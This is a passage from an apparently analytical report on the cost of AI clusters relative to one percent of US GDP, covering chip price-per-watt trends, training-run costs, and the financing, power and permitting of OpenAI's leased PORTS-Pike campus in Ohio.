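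Whether a cluster crosses the threshold can also depend on who owns its power plants. If a utility builds them, the cluster's owner pays for them gradually through electricity bills, and the site's cost doesn't include them. Suppose two companies each build a 5.8 IT-GW cluster at $55 billion per gigawatt. The company that buys its power from a utility spends $319 billion and stays below the threshold. The other also buys its own gas plants, spends $342 billion and crosses it, although the two clusters can do the same work.

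It seems reasonable to include the cost of power plants that the owner buys to serve the cluster, since the cluster cannot run without them. For gas plants, including them changes the estimate by less than the uncertainty about the price of a rack does.

### One-gigawatt and five-gigawatt sites

A site with one IT-GW costs 0.13 percent of current GDP at Epoch's figure of $44 billion per IT-GW, and 0.17 percent at $55 billion. At the same prices, five IT-GW cost 0.67 percent and 0.83 percent. To reach one percent of current GDP, a five-gigawatt cluster would have to cost $66 billion per IT-GW, more than any of the estimates for Vera Rubin. At the highest of those estimates, the cluster and a full set of gas plants would together cost just about one percent.

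In November 2025, the most expensive site in Epoch's database was Microsoft's Fairwater, which Epoch expected to cost more than $100 billion when complete. That is about 0.3 percent of current GDP.

Epoch AI (2025) estimated that investment in AI data centers could exceed $300 billion by the end of 2025, about one percent of US GDP. A single cluster at the threshold would therefore cost about as much as this estimate for all AI data centers together.

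At full power, a cluster with 6 IT-GW would need 7.8 gigawatts, which is a large load for one customer but only about 1.3 percent of the average load on the US grid. That percentage is based on Epoch's estimate that 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of the average US load.

The same site would be much harder to fit into a smaller country. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at 90 percent of the UK's power, 50 percent of France's and 25 percent of Japan's. The site would therefore use nearly a quarter of the UK's average load, about 13 percent of French power and 6 or 7 percent of Japanese power. Epoch describes its percentages as shares of generating capacity, but they fit average output better, because elsewhere it gives the same 90 percent for the UK's average load.

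### From the price of a cluster to the cost of a run

To find the cost of one training run, one has to charge the run only for the time and the share of the cluster that it uses:

cost of run = IT-GW used × yearly cost per IT-GW × days ÷ 365

For Blackwell hardware, Epoch's model puts the yearly cost at $8.5 billion per IT-GW.

On that basis, a cluster of 7 IT-GW, close to what one percent of GDP buys at Epoch's or Foxconn's prices, would cost about $60 billion a year. A training run that used all of it for 100 days would cost about $16 billion, or 0.05 percent of GDP, a twentieth of Cotra's ceiling.

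The next table shows results under other assumptions. The Vera Rubin row uses a smaller cluster, because one percent of GDP buys fewer gigawatts of Vera Rubin hardware, and a yearly cost of $12 billion, from applying Epoch's method to Vera Rubin prices. The rental row uses the top of the market range that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gives.

| Assumption | Yearly cost per IT-GW | Size of cluster | Cost of a 100-day run | Share of GDP | Cluster needed for a one-year run costing 1% of GDP |
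|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, Epoch's standard case | $8.5 billion | 7 IT-GW | $16 billion | 0.05% | 39 IT-GW |
| Blackwell, hardware lasts seven years | $7 billion | 7 IT-GW | $13 billion | 0.04% | 47 IT-GW |
| Blackwell, hardware lasts three years | $13 billion | 7 IT-GW | $25 billion | 0.08% | 25 IT-GW |
| Vera Rubin, Epoch's method | $12 billion | 6 IT-GW | $20 billion | 0.06% | 28 IT-GW |
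| Rented at the top of the market range | $15 billion | 7 IT-GW | $29 billion | 0.09% | 22 IT-GW |

The 100-day run costs less than a tenth of one percent of GDP in every row. Vera Rubin makes little difference to this cost because the same $331 billion buys fewer gigawatts, but each one costs more to use.

These figures leave out researchers' salaries, data and the smaller experiments that come before a large run. Experiments can use a lot of computing, but even if a developer used the entire 7 IT-GW cluster for a year on one model, including experiments and failed attempts, the computing would cost $60 billion, or 0.18 percent of GDP.

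Public statements about the cost of AI are often unclear about whether a figure is the price of the cluster or the cost of a training run. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that building an AI model may one day cost $100 billion. That sum would buy a cluster of about 2 IT-GW, but using $100 billion of computing in a 100-day run would require about 43 IT-GW at Epoch's yearly cost.

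### What a run costing one percent of GDP would take

At $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year, a year-long training run costing $300 billion would need about 35 IT-GW. A run costing $331 billion, the current threshold, would need about 39 IT-GW.

Buying 39 IT-GW at $44 billion each would cost $1.7 trillion, or about 5 percent of GDP. With overhead, the cluster would need about 51 gigawatts of facility power. That is more than 8 percent of the average US load by Epoch's measure, and about one and a half times the UK's.

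To spend one percent of GDP on a shorter run of 100 days, a developer would need an even bigger cluster, about 142 IT-GW. The equipment would cost more than $6 trillion, nearly a fifth of a year's US output, and running it would take power equal to about 30 percent of the average US load.

Alternatively, the developer could keep the 7 IT-GW cluster and train for longer. At $60 billion a year, the cost would reach $331 billion after about five and a half years. By then the owner would probably be replacing much of the original hardware, and a run started later with newer chips and better methods might have overtaken this one long before it finished.

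A run can, however, be split across clusters. If developers learn to train efficiently across distant sites, ten sites of 4 IT-GW each could together carry out a year-long run costing one percent of GDP. Each site would cost $176 billion at Epoch's 2025 prices, well below one percent of GDP, although the combined equipment would cost about 5 percent.

### What a one percent cluster implies about Cotra's ceiling

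If a company finished a $331 billion cluster tomorrow, spending would still be below Cotra's ceiling, because a typical training run on the cluster would cost about a twentieth of the $331 billion.

Cotra expected growth in affordable computation to slow by about half once spending hit the ceiling. A forecaster who mistook the price of the cluster for the cost of a run would expect that slowdown too early. A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, which would take nearly nine years at Cotra's pace of one every two years.

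But spending on a run seems unlikely to grow by that much. Unless runs became much longer, a twentyfold increase would need about twenty times as much hardware, which means a $6 trillion cluster. Investors would probably refuse to pay for larger clusters long before the cost of a run reached one percent of GDP. If so, the price of the cluster would limit spending on runs well before Cotra's ceiling did.

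The full purchase price also matters because somebody has to commit the whole $331 billion before the first large run can start. A developer can't rent 7 IT-GW for 100 days and pay $16 billion, because no landlord would build such a cluster without a contract lasting years. Five years at Epoch's cost would come to about $300 billion, so even as a tenant the developer would be committing nearly the full purchase price.

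Cotra's precedents also support counting the full price. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium and plutonium for bombs. Several of them kept operating for years after the war, but the usual $2 billion total includes their whole construction cost. A test of whether a company has made a commitment on the scale of the Manhattan Project should likewise count the full price of its cluster.

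The full price of the cluster is the right cost for a particular model only if the cluster is worth almost nothing after the training run. Even if the chips became worthless after one year, the yearly cost would be about $31 billion per IT-GW, assuming $27 billion of hardware per IT-GW, a required return of 8 percent and $2 billion a year for everything else. A 100-day run on 7 IT-GW would then cost $60 billion, or only 0.18 percent of GDP. In practice, older chips can still be used to answer users' questions and run experiments after they are too slow for the largest training runs.

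The gap between the cost of a cluster and the cost of a training run would shrink if developers stopped training models in separate runs. A company might keep updating one model for years, using most of a cluster the whole time, and the cost of that computing would gradually approach the price of the cluster.

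## How better chips change the price of a gigawatt

Each generation of AI chips does more computation per dollar than the last. A gigawatt can still get more expensive, because it measures electrical power and newer chips do more computation per watt. By Nvidia's figures, the value of the equipment it could sell for one gigawatt rose from about $18 billion with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, to $40 billion with Vera Rubin.

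### Dollars per watt

Suppose an old chip costs $20,000, and a new one costs $40,000, runs three times as fast and draws the same 1,000 watts. The new chip makes computing a third cheaper. But a gigawatt still powers a million chips, ignoring everything else that uses electricity, and those chips now cost $40 billion instead of $20 billion.

In general:

hardware dollars per watt = (speed ÷ watts) ÷ (speed ÷ dollars) = energy efficiency ÷ price-performance

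Dividing a chip's energy efficiency (speed per watt) by its price-performance (speed per dollar) cancels out speed and leaves dollars per watt. One dollar per watt equals $1 billion per gigawatt. If energy efficiency grows at a yearly rate *e* and price-performance at a yearly rate *p*, dollars per watt change by a factor of (1 + e) ÷ (1 + p) each year. The hardware for a gigawatt therefore gets more expensive whenever efficiency improves faster than price-performance.

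Recent estimates of growth in energy efficiency and price-performance are so close that either rate could be higher. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts growth in energy efficiency at roughly 40 percent a year, but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers whole systems, found 34 percent. For price-performance, Epoch AI estimates growth of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. In current dollars, which the threshold uses, the rate is 45 percent. An older Epoch AI estimate of price-performance growth was 30 percent.

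The next table applies these rates for six years to Nvidia's $40 billion of hardware per gigawatt. It holds all other costs at $14 billion and uses the White House projection of a $438 billion threshold in 2032.

| Efficiency growth | Price-performance growth | Yearly change in dollars per watt | Hardware per gigawatt after six years | IT-GW that one percent of GDP buys in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
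| 34% | 45% | −8% | $25 billion | 11.3 |
| 40% | 45% | −3% | $32 billion | 9.4 |
| 34% | 30% | +3% | $48 billion | 7.1 |
| 40% | 30% | +8% | $62 billion | 5.7 |

At the same starting prices, one percent of GDP buys about 6.1 IT-GW today. By 2032, that amount could fall slightly or nearly double, depending on which published trends hold.

The trends are also hard to combine because they measure speed differently, and speed cancels out only if both rates use the same measure. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) compares chips in 16-bit arithmetic. The price-performance series uses each chip's best result in any number format, adjusted for precision, and weights it by how much buyers spent on that chip. Nvidia's GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, is faster than the GB200 mainly in 4-bit arithmetic, so it raises measured price-performance but adds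 little to measured efficiency.

Comparing dollars and watts directly avoids this problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that from 2019 to 2025 the hardware cost of leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and their power needs by a factor of 2.0, so dollars per watt fell about 5 percent a year. According to Epoch AI's overview, watts per dollar of chip spending are roughly flat. Neither finding is evidence that a gigawatt was about to become much more expensive, but both are based largely on chips older than Vera Rubin.

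### From the H100 to Vera Rubin

Dividing a machine's price by the power it draws gives a price per gigawatt for each chip generation. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that large cloud companies paid about $190,000 for a server with eight H100s by 2025, and that a GB200 rack cost $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on the buyer. Foxconn's price for a Vera Rubin rack was $9.1 million.

Nvidia rates its own H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, and ChinaTalk assumed 145 for a GB200 rack. Foxconn's rack count implies 281 kilowatts per Vera Rubin rack. If that includes cooling and other overhead of 20 percent, the rack itself draws about 234. The speeds below are Nvidia's ratings for 8-bit arithmetic, which come to about 0.36 exaflops for a GB200 rack and 1.2 for a Vera Rubin rack. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.)

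| | H100 server | GB200 rack | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $190,000 | $3.2 million | $9.1 million |
| Power | 10.2 kW | 145 kW | 234 kW |
| Speed, in H100-equivalents | 8 | 182 | 606 |
| H100-equivalents per kilowatt | 0.78 | 1.26 | 2.59 |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $23,800 | $17,600 | $15,000 |
| Hardware dollars per watt | $19 | $22 | $39 |

From GB200 to Vera Rubin, energy efficiency improved by a factor of 2.06 and price-performance by a factor of 1.17. The hardware for a gigawatt therefore became 76 percent more expensive (2.06 / 1.17 = 1.76), even though computing became cheaper.

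Nvidia's executives have described the same pattern. In November 2025, Huang put Nvidia's part of the cost of a gigawatt at $20 billion to $25 billion for Hopper, about $30 billion for Blackwell and more for Rubin, according to Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*. Kress's August 2026 figures start lower and rise faster.

The size of the last jump is uncertain. At Morgan Stanley's price of $7.8 million, a Vera Rubin rack costs $33 per watt. If Foxconn's figure of 281 kilowatts covers only the rack, the cost falls to $28 per watt, which is still more than a GB200 rack costs per watt, even at the top of SemiAnalysis's price range.

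The price per watt also depends on when the chips are bought. In 2023, when H100s were scarce, SemiAnalysis put the price of an eight-chip server at $270,000, or $26 per watt. That was more than a large cloud company later paid per watt for the GB200. The price per watt can fall late in a chip generation, as the seller cuts prices, and jump when the next generation arrives.

From the H100 to Vera Rubin, efficiency grew about 37 percent a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run trend. Price-performance, measured from the 2023 price, grew only about 25 percent a year. Epoch's 49 percent estimate ends in the last quarter of 2025, before Vera Rubin shipped, and includes a doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell. That estimate is probably too optimistic for predicting what a gigawatt will cost in the next few years.

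Dollars per watt have risen so far, though some forecasters expected them to fall. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent will fall from $50,000 to $15,000, while the power it needs will fall from 1.3 kilowatts to 0.55. That would take the cost from about $38 per watt to $27. Computing has become cheaper and more efficient, as the forecast projected, but the power needed for a given amount of computing has fallen faster than the cost.

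### Memory prices and Nvidia's margin

Morgan Stanley estimated that a Vera Rubin rack costs $3.8 million more than a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Memory explains much of the increase. It accounts for about $2 million of the new rack's price, up 435 percent, which implies an increase of about $1.6 million. The GPUs add about $1.5 million more. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts their cost at almost $4 million, compared with $2.5 million for the GB300's.

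Newer racks also contain more memory and storage. A Vera Rubin rack has 54 terabytes of CPU memory, compared with 17 in a GB200 rack. It has about $1 million of flash storage, while a GB200 rack had almost none.

Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million per rack is higher than Morgan Stanley's because of the price of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached directly to each GPU. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein expects this memory to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, and found that a price of about $16.60 would bring its estimate close to Morgan Stanley's. At 20.7 terabytes per rack, the higher memory price adds about $750,000 to the cost of a rack. The $1.3 million difference between the two estimates would therefore cover the extra memory cost and a markup, and would add about $5.6 billion to the price of a gigawatt.

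A rise in memory prices makes a rack more expensive without changing its speed or power draw, so price-performance falls, efficiency stays the same, and dollars per watt rise. Memory prices could fall if memory makers expand production, and a gigawatt ordered after that would cost several billion dollars less.

Nvidia is absorbing part of the increase. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company expects a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent in the current quarter, down from 74.8 percent. The selling price equals the cost divided by one minus the margin, so equipment that costs $1 to make sells for about $3.97 at a 74.8 percent margin and $3.51 at 71.5 percent. At the old margin, Nvidia's prices would be about 13 percent higher.

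A larger fall in the margin, to 60 percent, would cut the price of Vera Rubin equipment from $40 billion per gigawatt to about $25 billion, which is what Nvidia's part of a Blackwell gigawatt costs.

But Nvidia has had little reason to cut prices that far. Huang argued to investors in November 2025 that a customer with one gigawatt earns revenue in proportion to performance per watt. If a new chip doubles what a site can earn, its owner may pay much more per watt and still make more money. Performance in actual use can also improve more than the rated speeds imply. Nvidia promised that GB300 systems would produce ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per watt as Hopper systems. Supply is also short. In August 2026, Huang told analysts that demand would support growth well above the 70 percent that Nvidia's suppliers could deliver (Fortune, 2026).

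### Custom chips pull the other way

Google and Amazon get considerably more computing for each dollar. For chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price:

| Chip | Designer | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.8 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.4 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.9 |

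The comparison favors the custom chips because it uses the prices Google and Amazon themselves pay. Outside customers, some of whom have recently started buying TPUs directly, would probably pay more.

Google does pay less for its own chips, though. If a TPU v6e were as energy-efficient as a GB300, the formula implies that it would cost 60 percent less per watt. The saving on a whole site would be smaller, since Google still has to pay for buildings, cooling and cables.

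Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 accounted for about 79 percent of the spending in Epoch's data in the last quarter of 2025, so Nvidia still largely determined the average price. That share may be falling. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the computing power it shipped in the previous quarter. If buyers with enough engineers can switch to TPUs, Nvidia will find it harder to keep raising its price per watt.

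### How much computing a threshold cluster holds

Meta's Hyperion, a site under construction in Louisiana, indicates roughly how much computing a gigawatt will support in 2028. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its planned IT power at 1,632 megawatts, which gives 2.27 million H100-equivalents per IT-GW. At that density, a 6 IT-GW cluster would hold about 14 million H100-equivalents, and a 7 IT-GW cluster about 16 million.

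Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide through 2025. One cluster of 7 IT-GW would have about four-fifths as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by then combined, and more than ten times as much as Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists Colossus 2 as the largest site today, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

But quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world total grows at that rate in 2026, it will reach about 50 million by the end of the year, and 16 million would be less than a third of that.

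The 16 million figure depends on which chips Hyperion uses. Epoch AI usually works out a site's computing power from its electrical capacity and the type of chip it expects there, so Hyperion's density is partly an assumption. The Vera Rubin racks in the table above would give 18 million in 7 IT-GW, while GB200 racks would give only about 9 million. Four more years of efficiency growth at 34 to 40 percent a year would raise Hyperion's density to between 7 million and 9 million per IT-GW, so a 7 IT-GW cluster equipped in 2032 should hold 50 million to 60 million.

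H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed. Memory and the links between chips also affect how well a cluster runs large models, and both have been improving. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents may therefore understate a new cluster's value for serving users.

### A fixed target or a growing budget

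Whether better chips keep a cluster below one percent of GDP depends on what its builder wants.

Better chips lower the bill for a company that needs a fixed amount of computing, such as 16 million H100-equivalents. The company pays less for each unit of computing, and because its cluster needs less power, it also pays for fewer buildings, transformers and chillers. A company that instead spends a fixed $331 billion gets more computing.

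The next table uses the hardware prices above plus $14 billion per gigawatt for everything else, and leaves out networking between racks.

| Hardware | Cost of 16 million H100-equivalents | IT power needed | H100-equivalents for $331 billion | IT power of that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $666 billion | 20.4 GW | 8 million | 10.1 GW |
| GB200 | $460 billion | 12.7 GW | 11.5 million | 9.2 GW |
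| Vera Rubin | $327 billion | 6.2 GW | 16.2 million | 6.3 GW |

The company with a fixed target pays just under 1 percent of GDP instead of 2 percent, while the one with a fixed budget gets twice the computing with about 40 percent less power.

From 2024 to 2026, AI developers acted much more like the company that spends its whole budget, and their budgets also grew. If they had wanted a fixed amount of computing, a 49 percent yearly gain in price-performance would have cut their chip bills by a third each year. Instead, spending on the chips in Epoch AI's price-performance data rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Training costs for the largest models have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and training computation by a factor of 5, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth in computation. Anthropic's spending on computing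 has been growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The same pattern holds at the largest sites, where builders have used the efficiency gains and also added more electricity. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months.

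AI users seem to respond similarly to lower prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from more expensive models.

This evidence comes from a boom, when investors would fund almost any increase and suppliers could not meet demand. It does not rule out a point where developers have enough computing, or where more of it earns too little. Cotra's forecast included something like a fixed target, the computation needed to train transformative AI, but a developer that reached it would probably want more computing to run the model and train the next one.

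Many builders start from a fixed amount of power, because a grid connection or a gas plant takes years to arrange. A higher price per watt therefore directly raises their total cost. At a typical Blackwell price, an 8 IT-GW cluster would cost slightly less than the current threshold, so its owner could cross it with the same amount of power by waiting for better chips.

### Replacing the chips

Owners also have to replace chips, so total spending on a site can far exceed the cost of the equipment running there. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Chips can stay in use for other work after that, and Epoch puts their typical lifespan at 3 to 6 years.

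If an owner spends the same amount on hardware every year, the hardware in operation can never have cost more than:

yearly hardware spending × years that the hardware stays in use

A threshold cluster of 6 IT-GW has about $247 billion of hardware, and the remaining $84 billion is in buildings, cooling and power equipment. Replacing hardware as it reaches the end of its life would cost the owner $82 billion a year if chips last three years, $62 billion if they last four and $41 billion if they last six. A company that spent $50 billion a year on chips with a four-year life would never have more than $200 billion of hardware at the site, so the cluster would stay below the threshold.

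Replacing old chips matters less while spending is growing quickly. If a company doubles its purchases every year, the last four years account for 94 percent of everything it has ever bought, so retiring older chips makes little difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its totals for a similar reason. Retirements become important once spending levels off, which is likely to happen as a site approaches the most its owner can afford.

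Replacing a site's hardware can also push it over the threshold. If Nvidia's equipment costs what the company says and everything else costs $14 billion per gigawatt, an 8 IT-GW site full of Blackwell hardware would cost $312 billion, just below today's threshold. If the owner replaced all of that hardware in 2030 at Vera Rubin prices, the equipment in operation would have cost $432 billion, more than that year's projected threshold of $398 billion, even though the site would use no more power. Total spending would be $632 billion, including $200 billion for the Blackwell hardware no longer in use.

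Such a refit would probably cost more than the chips alone. A Vera Rubin rack draws over 50 percent more power than a GB200 rack, so the owner would need to change the cooling and wiring. In 2025, Bernstein expected data centers to move to 800-volt power systems by 2027 and spending on power components inside each rack to rise as much as seven or eight times. An owner may therefore find it easier to put new chips in new buildings and leave the old ones running.

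## Announced sites of five gigawatts or more

At $55 billion per IT-GW, one percent of GDP buys 6 IT-GW today and about 8 in 2032. Several developers have announced sites of roughly that size, but most have no customer for the whole site. The largest site with a signed customer is the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has leased about 8 IT-GW for 20 years.

The site is in and around a closed federal plant that enriched uranium during the Cold War. Its developer is SB Energy, which the Japanese investment group SoftBank controls. SB Energy plans to open the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and finish in 2032. Satellite images from late October and early November 2026 show cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

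### Who owns, supplies and pays

PORTS-Pike has no single budget, because different organizations will own its parts. In a joint announcement with Nvidia in August, SB Energy (2026) said it will build, own and operate the data center and rent it to OpenAI. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment, and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

The rent does not cover the computing hardware. SB Energy provides the buildings, power and cooling up to the rack, and customers bring the servers and chips, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the company's November stock-market filing. OpenAI therefore has to buy the hardware, which is the most expensive part of the site, or find someone else to finance it.

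SB Energy has to raise the construction money first, and OpenAI will start paying rent only as finished capacity becomes available. OpenAI plans to pay with revenue and money from investors, and warns that the development depends on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing (OpenAI, 2026).

SB Energy has little of that money itself. It began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI infrastructure only in 2025 (Latitude Media, 2026). It has no data center in operation. At the end of September 2026, it held about $1 billion in unrestricted cash, but it estimated that its contracted projects would need $176 billion in capital spending over roughly six years.

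In August the financing was still undecided. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, reported that SoftBank and a stock-market listing might supply the equity, with project loans and perhaps bonds making up the rest. SB Energy filed for the listing on September 1, reportedly hoping to raise $5 billion to $7 billion, which would cover at most 4 percent of the planned spending. By October it was considering a delay until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

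### Eight gigawatts or ten

Some news reports describe PORTS-Pike as an eight-gigawatt site and others as a ten-gigawatt one. The lower figure is the IT power in OpenAI's lease (8,024 megawatts), and the higher one is the new generating capacity that SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build for the site.

PJM, the regional grid operator, is studying about 9,570 megawatts of demand from the site, according to Salley (2026), in *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits*. That is 1.19 times the leased IT power, toward the low end of the usual range for the ratio of facility power to IT power. The eight gigawatts can therefore be used in the cost calculation without an allowance for cooling.

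A term sheet from Pike County (2026) allows up to 17 data center buildings. If all were the same size, each would have about 470 megawatts of IT power, nearly half as much as the largest site running in December 2026.

OpenAI wants the capacity for both training models and serving users. It did not say in its announcement whether all 17 buildings would work together as one cluster, so the site could cost more than one percent of GDP even if no single cluster there does.

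The schedule is fast for a developer without a working data center. After opening 800 megawatts in 2028, SB Energy would have to add an average of 1.8 IT-GW a year to finish in 2032, which is almost four buildings a year and nearly twice the IT power of today's largest site. The expected construction time has already grown from the four years the Department of Energy expected in March to the six OpenAI expects now, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*.

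### What Nvidia guarantees

SB Energy's lenders need some assurance that they will be repaid if OpenAI stops paying rent. Nvidia argues in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that companies like OpenAI have strong demand but lack the long credit history needed to secure such sites alone. Nvidia has therefore agreed to guarantee part of the value of the first 4.25 IT-GW, up to a total of $105 billion.

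The arrangement is a residual value guarantee, like those in many car leases. The guarantee takes effect for each building when SB Energy finishes construction and the lease starts, which Nvidia expects to happen in phases between 2028 and 2030. If OpenAI later becomes insolvent or misses its rent, SB Energy first looks for another tenant at the same price, then for a buyer. Nvidia pays only if the money recovered falls short of a guaranteed minimum.

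If the guaranteed minimum for a building were $10 billion and a replacement lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe the $3 billion difference. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such loss, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

After a default, Nvidia can become the tenant, have SB Energy look for another tenant or a buyer, or let the lease lapse. It can delay this choice for up to a year if it covers some of the project's costs in the meantime. Its obligation ends after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating or ends the lease as the lease allows, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*.

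In July, news reports put the guarantee under discussion at about $250 billion for the whole site. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, treats the final figure as a sign that investors are worried about Nvidia financing its own customers. But most of the cut came from the signed guarantee covering only about half the site. Per IT-GW, the guarantee fell from $31 billion to about $25 billion.

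Those worries still have some basis. Nvidia expects the first 4.25 IT-GW to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue for each generation of chips installed there, so it is helping to finance buildings that only its own products can fill. Jensen Huang denies that the financing is circular, arguing that OpenAI will pay the rent. But if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a major customer and might also have to make payments on the buildings.

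The guarantee does not cover the chips, unfinished buildings or the other half of the site. Nvidia has an option to back the remaining capacity, which the stock-market filing puts at 3.78 gigawatts. The site's cost would come near one percent of GDP only with that capacity. If Nvidia declines, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). SB Energy can end the leases if the required credit support is late, and OpenAI can also terminate them if construction misses certain milestones.

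### Gas plants and transmission lines

The first 800 megawatts can run largely on the existing equipment of AEP, the local utility. The rest of the site needs new power plants and transmission lines. SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation for about $33 billion. They also plan $4.2 billion of transmission, which SB Energy has promised to pay for.

The Ohio gas plants would cost about $3,600 per kilowatt, well above the $2,500 assumed earlier in this report. According to S&P Global, the utility Entergy plans to spend $12.9 billion, or just under $2,500 per kilowatt, on 5.2 gigawatts of gas plants for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. The Ohio total may cover more than the plants themselves, or it may reflect higher prices for turbines ordered later.

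SB Energy does not expect to own the gas plants. Another SoftBank company would develop and operate them for an entity that the US Commerce Department and an arm of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation would jointly own. The money would come from Japan's investment commitments under a trade deal with the United States.

In *Portsmouth Data Center*, an application for help with federal permits, SB Energy wrote that the Commerce Department had awarded funding for the gas plants. In its stock-market filing, however, the company stated that it had no agreement, not even a non-binding one, with any government body on funding, building, owning or operating them. Both statements could be true if the other SoftBank company holds the award, but in November SB Energy still described the plants as "not yet financed or constructed".

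Access to turbines is also uncertain. In November, SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to step back from reservations for power equipment. SB Energy still says it has access to turbine reservations that fit its schedule.

The developer of the gas plants is seeking approval for them one at a time:

| Plant | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.77 gigawatts | Application before the Ohio Power Siting Board; staff report due December 5, hearings on December 10 and January 6 |
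| 5 gigawatts | Pre-application stage |
| About 3.5 gigawatts | Appears only in a PJM filing |

Cape Fear Advisors compiled this list from state and PJM filings. The three plants total about 10.3 gigawatts, more than the 9.2 gigawatts in SB Energy's plan. SB Energy has not explained how the two figures relate. No application for a gas pipeline for the site was on file as of November 12.

If the first two plants ran at full output with no reserve, they and the existing grid connection would support about 6.5 IT-GW, given the site's ratio of 1.19. The last 1.5 IT-GW would need the third plant or more grid power. At $55 billion per IT-GW, a 6.5 IT-GW site would cost about $358 billion, above today's threshold but below the one for 2032.

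The transmission project is further along. AEP has chosen a route for roughly 50 miles of 765-kilovolt line, among the highest voltages on the US grid. The parties to its state siting case filed a settlement on November 3 whose conditions include PJM's study of the site. The line would let the campus draw on power plants elsewhere, but Latitude Media doubts that PJM could supply the full load, because the PJM region is already short of capacity.

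### Permits and the county agreement

SB Energy applied to the Army Corps of Engineers in May 2026 for a permit covering construction on private land next to the federal site. In June, the government accepted the project into FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal reviews and publishes a schedule for them but does not waive any environmental law. Agencies are scheduled to finish key parts of the current review in late December 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*.

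The project's page on the federal permitting dashboard describes only two data center buildings, on about 1,300 acres. A favorable decision in December would therefore let the first phase go ahead, but SB Energy would probably need further approvals for many of the other 15 buildings.

Ohio's environmental agency has to decide on state water permits because the campus would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands. In July the agency found part of the application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives. It held a public meeting on November 4 and accepted comments until November 12.

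The Pike County commissioners approved their nonbinding term sheet with SB Energy on November 18 and scheduled a public comment session for November 24. Salley (2026) reports in *Pike County takes public comment Nov. 24* that the commissioners would still have to negotiate a final agreement and consider it at another public meeting.

Under the proposed terms, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay $1.5 billion to the county, schools and other local bodies over that period if it builds all 17. A further $300 million during construction and a guaranteed minimum of local sales tax would bring the package to between $3.3 billion and $4.1 billion.

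That is a large sum for Pike County but less than one percent of the cost of a $440 billion site. Most of the annual payments depend on how many buildings are operating, so the county would receive much less if SB Energy stopped after the first phase.

### Where the $500 billion figure comes from

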